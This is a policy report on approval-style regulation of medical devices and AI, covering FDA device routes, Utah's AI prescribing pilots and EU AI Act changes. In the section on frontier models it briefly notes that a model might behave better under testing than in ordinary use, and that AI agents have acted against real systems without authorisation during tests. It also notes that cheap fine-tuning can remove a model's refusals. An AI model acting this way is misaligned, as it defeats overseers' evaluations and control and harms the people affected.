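The 1976 law sorts devices by risk. Class I devices, such as bandages and tongue depressors, mostly need no review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, sustain life or could cause serious injury, and they generally need approval based on clinical evidence.

Most devices that the FDA reviews take an easier route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same purpose, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Clearance, as the FDA calls this, usually doesn't require a clinical trial. The older device may have entered the market by resembling another, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a product that nobody tested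 properly.

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used this route for an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. The parts could shed metal into the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the product line in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of the hips worldwide. In a British register of joint replacements, about 13% of patients with this model needed another operation within five years. Johnson & Johnson agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims.

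The FDA also cleared mesh that surgeons inserted through the vagina to support sagging pelvic organs, partly because it resembled mesh for repairing hernias. Some women suffered chronic pain, bleeding and damage to nearby organs. Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA received 2,874 reports of complications from this and a related use of mesh. In 2016 it moved mesh for organ support into Class III, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it. By then more than 100,000 women had sued over pelvic mesh.

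The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year by comparing them with older ones, and very few cause harm on this scale. Requiring a large trial for every new wheelchair would delay many small improvements. The comparison works badly when small differences accumulate from one device to the next, or when a new device is used in a different part of the body from the older one. An AI law that let developers release a model because it resembled an approved one would have the same weakness.

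### Products outside the FDA's reach

Dietary supplements contain substances that can act like drugs, but a 1994 law lets companies sell them without approval. The FDA must show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from the market. It proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant in slimming pills, in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004, after reports had linked it to more than 150 deaths. The agency's power can therefore depend on who has the burden of proof.

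The FDA also has little control over tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, including many genetic and cancer tests. It had long chosen not to regulate most of them. In 2024 it decided to phase in the rules for devices, but a federal court in Texas struck down that decision in March 2025, holding that these tests are professional services rather than devices. The FDA didn't appeal. Another federal agency oversees the quality of the laboratories, but it does not check whether a test's results are useful for patients.

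The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including billing programs, many patient record systems, and apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle. Software that advises doctors is also exempt if it does not analyse scans or similar signals and the doctor can independently check the reasons for its advice. Doctors may struggle to check those reasons when the advice comes from a large language model, which can give a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

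The FDA does not regulate most low-risk wellness products. A watch that tracks sleep for general interest needs no review, but one marketed as detecting a sleep disorder does. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software for doctors. For example, some wearables that estimate blood pressure can now qualify as wellness products if their makers make no medical claims.

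A general chatbot can fall outside the FDA's control because whether software is a device depends largely on its intended use, which the FDA judges mainly from what the company says about it. When OpenAI launched a health service within ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet a patient may ask the chatbot whether a chest pain is serious and follow the answer. If another company sold the same model as a tool for diagnosing chest pain, that company would probably need the FDA's permission. HIPAA has a similar gap for consumer chatbots.

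### AI devices and the 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* dates the earliest to 1995. Many analyse medical images, and most came through the 510(k) route. In October 2023 the FDA stated that none of the devices on its list used a large language model. The list has more than doubled since then, but its size does not show whether any of the newer devices use one.

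Few of these devices have been shown to improve patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. A program that only sharpens a scan may not need a trial of survival rates, and the search could have missed unregistered studies. Even so, FDA clearance of an AI device, unlike approval of a drug, seldom means that trials have shown a benefit to patients.

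In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper with 26 questions, asking for advice on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA's paper would sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A program that gives a doctor information would rank low on independence, while one that writes prescriptions by itself would rank high.

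The paper also considers connecting the model layer with the application layer through a confidential file about a general-purpose model. The company that trains the model could give the file to the FDA, and device makers that build on the model could refer to it. The FDA could then learn about the model without having to approve it. The file would not authorise the model for medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

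Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) highlights that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The record of unfinished drug studies is a reason for caution, although performance data is easier to collect from software than from pills. Some products may already be taking this route. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the government is letting medical AI reach patients before companies prove its safety.

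The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for how the devices perform, since developers are best able to evaluate them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports ranking devices by how independently they operate and how much harm they could cause, but warns that a badly designed system could delay useful products. The Chamber also wants software that Congress exempted to stay exempt.

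Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over a device that does a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA regulates drugs and devices, while the states license doctors, but an AI system that prescribes medicine is partly a device and partly a practitioner.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has handled AI prescribing through its licensing power. A 2024 law lets a state office temporarily waive particular rules for a company so that officials can see how an AI product performs. In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew patients' prescriptions with AI. The agreement covers 192 medicines for conditions such as asthma and anxiety, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The system asks about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, and must pass complicated cases to a doctor.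 It cannot start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs such as opioids.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of permission. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the system proves consistently safe, doctors instead review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and eventually check only a random sample. Doctors must review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and the later sample is about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Doctronic reports to the state every month, and the state can change or cancel the pilot.

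In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They complained that nobody had consulted the board, and warned that patients who renew without a proper assessment could stay on outdated treatments for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board has only an advisory role, and the state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. Utah also approved a second pilot that month, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines for stable patients, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

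A third company, Nolla Health, began using AI in October to write new prescriptions, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Patients with mild or moderate acne upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health, and the AI can prescribe creams and other skin treatments. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions for roughly the next 400 to 500 patients after they are issued, and then check samples. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, this time the state involved members of the medical board in developing the pilot.

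Checking 100 or 250 prescriptions can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors found no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 250 prescriptions, the limit would be about 1.2%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, especially as Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but it is less reassuring for heart medicines, where a 1% rate of serious errors could kill people.

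The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) contains some useful protections. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm and may not sell patients' data. The waiver lasts a year, covers only the services in Nolla's proposal and is not a state endorsement. Federal law still applies, so the FDA could decide that the software is a device that needs its permission.

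Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, called Utah's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" in the title of an article about Doctronic (reproduced in Bressman, 2026, *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar*). According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), he and other critics do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want the systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years and pass examinations before they receive a licence. Utah's staged checks resemble the supervision of a junior doctor, but there is no common examination that every system must pass first.

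### Whether frontier models could go through approval

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing with a veto. They argue that it works for medicines because of several conditions, some of which frontier models meet far better than others.

A regulator needs an identifiable product to approve. A drug is a particular molecule, so regulators can combine evidence from thousands of patients who took it. A frontier model has no such fixed identity, and even connecting it to new tools can give it new abilities. The FDA has the same difficulty with medical AI. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency's discussion paper notes that generative devices accept open-ended questions, give different answers to similar ones, and change when the underlying model does. A regulator could approve one version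 of a model with specified safeguards and agree on some future changes in advance, as the FDA already does with some device makers. The regulator would still have to decide which other changes require a new application.

Regulators also need to know which firms to watch, and this is where frontier AI most resembles medicine. Training a leading model takes so much money and computing power that few companies can do it, and the owners of large data centres could help detect an unreported training run. But more companies may be able to train such models as computing needs fall, and anyone with suitable computers can deploy a model whose weights are public. Licensed doctors and pharmacists control how people use an approved drug, but nothing similar exists for most uses of AI.

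The risks must be measurable, which is the hardest condition for frontier models to meet. Researchers know that drugs can damage the liver, and they can detect the damage and estimate how often it happens. They can measure some AI risks similarly, such as how often a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, but they have no comparable record for a catastrophe that has never happened. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

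Finally, the regulator must be able to see both testing and development. A drug company can hardly hide a large trial, because it involves hospitals, patients and outside scientists, but an AI developer can test a model on its own computers and keep an unfavourable result to itself. A 2023 presidential order required some American developers to report test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The federal framework for access to models before release is voluntary.

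Development matters because an AI model can be dangerous before its release. A failed drug usually stays on a shelf, but thieves could copy a model's weights. AI agents have also acted against real systems without authorisation during tests. Approval at the point of sale would come too late to address these risks, so Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring permission for some training runs or data centres.

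Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, alongside statistics and the science of clinical trials. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could build the knowledge that approval needs. European drug regulators began with weaker standards than the FDA's and gradually moved towards them, so countries do not always compete to have the laxest rules. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience is a poor strategy if one of the early failures is catastrophic.

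### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argues that governments should start building an approval system for AI now. It considers general-purpose models at least as complex as Class III medical devices and potentially as dangerous. Because a fault in one model can spread to every product built on it, the institute recommends requiring developers to get approval before they release a model. Sector regulators would separately approve high-risk products that use the model.

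The institute's main reason is that an approval system would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that the model was safe. Connor Dunlop, one of the researchers, said in *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023) that early access to models left British officials to find any dangers themselves. Approval would also let officials learn from each application, as the FDA's staff have done.

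AI Now agrees that regulators have the most power before a product goes on sale, but it takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. It thinks FDA-style approval suits applications much better than the underlying models. A regulator can test whether a hiring tool selects good candidates fairly, but it cannot list, let alone test, every use of a general-purpose model. AI Now would require developers to document their models, and suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide to risks that spread through a whole system. It also wants companies to prove that their AI products work, and some companies might fail to do so.

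The disagreement is partly about different risks. Testing applications suits risks such as discrimination in hiring, but not a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, because that person may never use an approved application. The Ada Lovelace Institute has the better argument about where to require approval for such abilities, even though the tests for them are still poor.

The idea has also had some support in the Trump administration. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the government was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House soon distanced itself from the remark, according to Out of Control.

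Out of Control's central objection is that a model has uses in every field. Delaying a heart drug harms people with heart disease, while delaying a frontier model could hold back medical research, cybersecurity and much of the economy. It also points out that many models are obsolete within 10 to 15 months, so a model that waited as long as a new chemical does at the EPA might be out of date before anyone could use it. The essay adds that large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than start-ups, and that requiring permission for a tool that produces speech may violate the US Constitution.

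The harm from delay would depend heavily on the design of the approval system. People could keep using older models during a review, so they would lose only the new model's advantages, though these may be large. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that compliance could favour large companies and suggests lighter rules for small ones. Merlin Stein, its other researcher on the project, cited an estimate that the EU's rules for the most powerful models would add less than 2% to costs, but those rules are weaker than the approval system he proposes. A review of a few weeks, limited to the most capable models, would be far less burdensome than the years of trials a drug needs, but it would also provide much weaker evidence of safety.

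## AI in medical devices and machinery under two sets of European rules

The European Union already had detailed safety laws for medical devices, machinery, toys, lifts and many other products when it adopted the AI Act in 2024. A program that reads X-rays or stops a forklift before it hits someone can therefore fall under both this general law on AI and a law for its industry.

### Private certifiers and the breast implant scandal

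For all but the simplest medical devices sold in the EU, the manufacturer must prove to a certifying company, called a notified body, that the device meets EU requirements. No European agency approves devices as the FDA does. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which national authorities designate and supervise. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines the evidence on the device and issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then put a CE mark on the device and sell it anywhere in the EU.

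A French scandal exposed the weakness of this system in 2010. Inspectors found that the manufacturer PIP had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade gel. About 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had audited the company for years, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each one.

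In 2017 the EU replaced its device laws with the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and a companion regulation on diagnostic tests of samples such as blood (IVDR). Both require stronger clinical evidence and unannounced audits. Certifiers had to apply for designation again, under stricter criteria. About 20 had qualified when the MDR began to apply in May 2021, fewer than half the number that had worked under the old law. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and received fewer than 2,000 certificates.

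Some manufacturers withdrew older devices rather than pay to certify them again. Citeline's *Council Of EU Supports Urgent MDR Action By European Commission* reported that health ministers backed urgent action to limit these withdrawals. The EU had already postponed the MDR by a year because of the pandemic. In 2023 it extended the old certificates, most of which would have expired by 2024, to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. It postponed the deadlines for diagnostic tests in 2022 and again in 2024. The second postponement also required companies to give warning before they interrupt supplies, according to Citeline's *MDR/IVDR Amending Document Finally Adopted*. Some tests can now stay on sale under the old rules until the end of 2029, almost twenty years after the scandal.

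### The AI Act's two lists of products

The AI Act reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" AI. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

AI is high-risk if it is either a product or a safety component of one, and if the law on that product requires an outside body to check it. A simple health app that its manufacturer can certify alone is therefore not high-risk on this basis.

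Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. The high-risk duties apply directly to AI in these products, and manufacturers show compliance through the procedure they already use for the product. Section B includes the laws on cars, trains and aircraft. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to AI in these products, but the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes the detailed rules for each sector.

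Section B avoids two overlapping sets of duties, but it protects people only once the new sector rules are written, and drafters can leave things out. For example, the AI Act originally omitted seven articles of the EU's aviation law under which the Commission makes technical rules. Legislators added them two years later.

### One diagnostic program under both laws

Suppose a company makes a program that looks for lung cancer in chest X-rays. A missed tumour could seriously harm a patient, so the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires a certifier to check the program. This MDR requirement also makes the program high-risk under the AI Act.

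| Duty | Medical device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence | Proof that the program works for its medical purpose | No equivalent |
| Risk management | Risks to health and safety | Mostly duplicated, but extends to fundamental rights |
| Quality system and technical file | Required | Mostly duplicated, with more detail on the AI |
| Outside check | Required | Same procedure, with more to examine |
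| Training data | No detailed rules | New: data must be representative, and the company must look for bias |
| Automatic logs | No general duty | New |
| Human oversight | Design must reduce errors by users | Partly new: staff must be able to understand and override the program |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Partly new: covers attacks such as tampering with training data |
| Incident reports | Serious harm to health | New but narrow: breaches of fundamental rights |
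| Hospital's conduct | Few duties | New: trained oversight, monitoring and keeping logs |

The AI Act reduces duplicate paperwork by letting the company keep one technical file and add the AI requirements to its existing quality system. For medical devices, it requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, because the MDR already covers injuries.

The new duties could matter to patients. If the company had trained its program mostly on X-rays of men, the program might miss more tumours in women than in men. A clinical study would reveal the problem only if it included enough women and reported their results separately. The AI Act requires the company to look for such bias in the data itself. Testing for ethnic bias may require sensitive data, which the AI Act lets the company use only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The company must restrict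 access to these data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

The hospital's duties are also largely new, because the MDR mostly regulates manufacturers. A well-tested program can still do harm if a hospital uses it on unsuitable patients or if its radiologists stop checking the results.

If the company built its program on a general-purpose model, the model's developer would have separate duties under the AI Act. The developer would also have to agree in writing to give the company the information and technical access it needs to comply. The FDA's proposed confidential file would serve a similar purpose, except that the developer would send the information to the regulator.

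The AI Act could not replace the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but not clinical evidence that a device helps doctors diagnose correctly. The open question is whether the extra AI duties should stay in the Act or move into device law.

### What legislators changed in 2026

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of the same Digital Omnibus package as its changes to the GDPR. Talks between Parliament and the member states collapsed in April 2026 over AI in products that already had their own safety laws (Köver, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, 2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the member states gave their final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final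 green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) took effect on 27 July.

The amendments postponed the high-risk duties. Those for uses such as recruitment will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The MDR had much the same problem because its stricter rules were introduced before there were enough certifiers to apply them.

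A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can also keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This grandfathering, like that under the original TSCA, gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major changes. It should matter less for AI than it did for chemicals because companies update software often, though that depends largely on which updates count as significant.

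In the largest structural change, legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its duties on quality systems, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

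Medical devices stayed in Section A. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the device industry's trade association MedTech Europe, attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. In their official explanation, legislators cited the "specific nature" of machinery and the need for simpler rules, but they gave no reason why a factory robot should leave the AI Act while a surgical robot remains.

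The device industry got some relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the law specific to a product already gives equal or better protection. It can then limit the matching duty in the AI Act, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. This power covers most of the manufacturer's duties but not the hospital's. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the two sets of paperwork.

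Other changes are meant to prevent another shortage of certifiers. A certifier will be able to apply for designation under both laws at once, where the product law provides for this. Existing device certifiers can assess AI in the meantime if authorities have already checked that they meet certain requirements, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the regulation's introductory text, this temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would run out about six months before the duties for devices begin. If designations take as long as they did under the MDR, manufacturers could again have too few certifiers.

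### The unfinished revision of device law

Medical devices may still follow machinery out of the AI Act's direct control. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate revision of the MDR and IVDR that would remove devices from the AI Act's high-risk regime, according to Medical Device Network. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that device law would then become the main framework for medical AI.

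The revision covers much more than AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices* describes it as a response to complaints that the current rules are burdensome and unpredictable and that some devices have become unavailable. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would end the requirement to renew certificates every five years, create faster routes for breakthrough devices and relax the risk classes of some products. The change in risk classes could also affect AI, because a program moved to a class that needs no certifier would no longer count as high-risk under the AI Act, even if devices stayed in Section A.

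TMF, a German medical research organisation, puts the expected savings from the revision at €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion from less administration. The estimate covers the whole package, so it does not show how much companies would save by leaving the AI Act.

In June 2026 member states welcomed the proposal but wanted more work on it, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Health ministers agreed on the member states' position on 8 December (Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ*, 2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, and medical devices remain in Section A until it takes effect.

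TÜV-Verband, the association of German certifiers to which TÜV Rheinland belongs, had warned in September against using the wider reform as cover for removing devices from the AI Act (TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)). TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a response to the December agreement, welcomed some of the changes but criticised the reduction in independent checks and the weaker safety requirements for AI. The association's members earn money from such checks, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the PIP scandal also gives it reason to know the harm that poor checks can do.

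### Double regulation or lost protection

MedTech Europe (2026) wants legislators to put the AI requirements into device law, so that companies avoid overlapping obligations while standards stay high. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) also considers high-risk AI overregulated. She calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time.

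The AI Act and European product laws do overlap. Legislators maintained in the amending regulation that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", but they also gave the Commission a power to remove duplicated duties. They acknowledged that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. The cost of the overlap is much less certain, because the high-risk duties have not yet applied to any medical device and any estimate of their cost is a forecast. The AI Act also already lets manufacturers merge much of the work required by the two sets of rules.

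Moving the AI duties into device law would not solve the shortage of certifiers. If the Commission transferred every requirement in full, certifiers would still have to examine the same training data and logs. Companies would have a single rulebook and avoid some conflicting interpretations, which could help small firms in particular, but much larger savings would probably require weaker duties.

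Trade unions fear that this will happen to machinery. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI. Ståhl and Romani object that the AI Act's safeguards no longer apply to such machines and that the replacements may not arrive until August 2028.

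The AI Act's duties for machinery were not due to start until August 2027, so workers have lost no existing protection. The postponement delays the new protections by a year for both workers and patients. If the Commission meets its deadline, the new machinery rules will start no later than the AI Act's duties for medical devices.

Ståhl and Romani also overstate their case when they say the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027, the regulation will require outside checks on safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. Some of these systems will also have to record data on their safety decisions, and manufacturers must keep that data for a year. It is less clear whether these rules cover a model that stops learning before it goes on sale, and they contain nothing like the AI Act's detailed requirements for training data.

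IndustriAll Europe, which represents industrial unions, also sees a major regulatory gap. It points out that negotiators on the Machinery Regulation had already cut the number of machinery categories that need an outside check from 25 to six. But two of those six concern machine learning in safety functions, so the cut affects conventional machines more than AI.

The unions have a stronger case about the transfer itself. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European workplace safety, concludes that the legislators meant to reorganise the obligations rather than abolish them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, manufacturers can use technical standards developed for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard can only help a company meet a legal duty, not create one. The omissions from aviation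 law show that legislators can leave out duties when they spread them across sector laws.

The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace. This duty no longer applies to AI safety components in machinery, and the legislators did not include it in the list of safeguards that the Commission must transfer. General workplace safety law partly fills the gap by requiring employers to consult workers about new technology.

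According to Köver, the European consumer organisation BEUC fears that the Commission could use its power to limit overlapping duties to remove other products from the AI Act indirectly. The adopted text makes that difficult, because the Commission can limit only specified duties, it must find that other rules provide equal protection, and Parliament or the member states can block its decision. The machinery exemption contains no comparable test, since it took effect before any replacement rules existed.

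Legislators could have avoided most of this risk by keeping machinery in Section A until the new rules were ready. Manufacturers would have had no extra duties before August 2028, and workers would still have had the AI Act's protection if the Commission missed its deadline.

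## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what an AI system is for, such as reading X-rays or sorting job applications. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models regardless of their use. Its duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, well before any of the high-risk duties start.

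### Why a law about uses gained a chapter on models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It sorted AI uses by level of risk, and its summary still presents the Act that way. Most uses carry few or no duties. At the highest level of risk, the Act bans practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour and, from December 2026, generating intimate images of people without their consent.

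This arrangement suits systems with a single purpose, which language models lack. The original proposal would mostly not have covered a language model until another company built it into a product such as a recruitment tool. That company would then have been responsible for training data it had never seen. The proposal also did not address capabilities that nobody sells as a product. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous even if every application built on it is a writing aid.

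Parliament and the member states both wanted rules for models but disagreed about how strict to make them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The next month, negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that these late additions depart from the rest of the Act's framework.

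### The definition and the computing threshold

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its versatility, which is hard to measure, so the Commission added a rule of thumb in 2025. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computing power its training used.

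The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread through the many products built on a model. The risk must also be one that could significantly affect the EU, through the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public safety. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 and similar models already qualify, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

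A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. It can change the threshold without a new law.

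Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Christoph (2026) explains in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the test assumes the models needing the most computing power are the most likely to pose systemic risks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warns that this could stop being true if progress no longer comes mainly from pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of data. Many more companies might then produce leading models. The Commission can designate models individually, but this would help only if its staff noticed each one.

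*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes the developers of models from the companies that fine-tune them, build them into products or use them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model normally counts as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for developers such as OpenAI. But someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less computing power, so the threshold is a poor measure of the risk that Williams and colleagues described.

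### What developers must do

A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces this chapter. The provider must also tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to meet their own duties. Providers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both requirements unless the model has systemic risk.

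EU copyright law lets authors and publishers forbid companies to mine their works for data, and the developer must have a policy for finding and respecting these refusals. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Rights holders need this summary because they can hardly object to a use of their work that they do not know about.

If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, including by having testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. It must also guard against attacks on the model and the computers that hold it.

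The burden of proof resembles that in REACH. A developer must produce evidence about its model but can release it without the AI Office's approval, whereas a drug company must wait for the FDA's. The Act also does not specify how thorough an evaluation must be or how much risk is acceptable.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of these details. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand participants commented, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

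The safety chapter names four risks that developers must always consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will measure each risk and the level of risk at which it would stop. Before releasing a model, it tests the model against this framework and sends the AI Office a Model Report with the results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It usually also has to bring in independent evaluators.

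The Code also gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm such as an injury. The rules therefore include all four parts that Schwab and colleagues identify in an enforceable reporting duty, although Christoph notes that the definition of a serious incident remains partly unsettled.

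The Code is voluntary soft law. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Those that don't sign have to show this another way and can expect more questions. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

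The Code's main weakness is that each developer proposes its own limit for acceptable risk. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer technical standards within, and the description also fits the Code. The AI Office can reject a framework as inadequate, but it has no agreed measure of adequacy. Christoph adds that evaluation methods are changing faster than anyone can standardise them, and that there are few qualified evaluators. Even so, once a developer has put its limits in writing, the AI Office can hold it to them.

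### The AI Office's powers and staff

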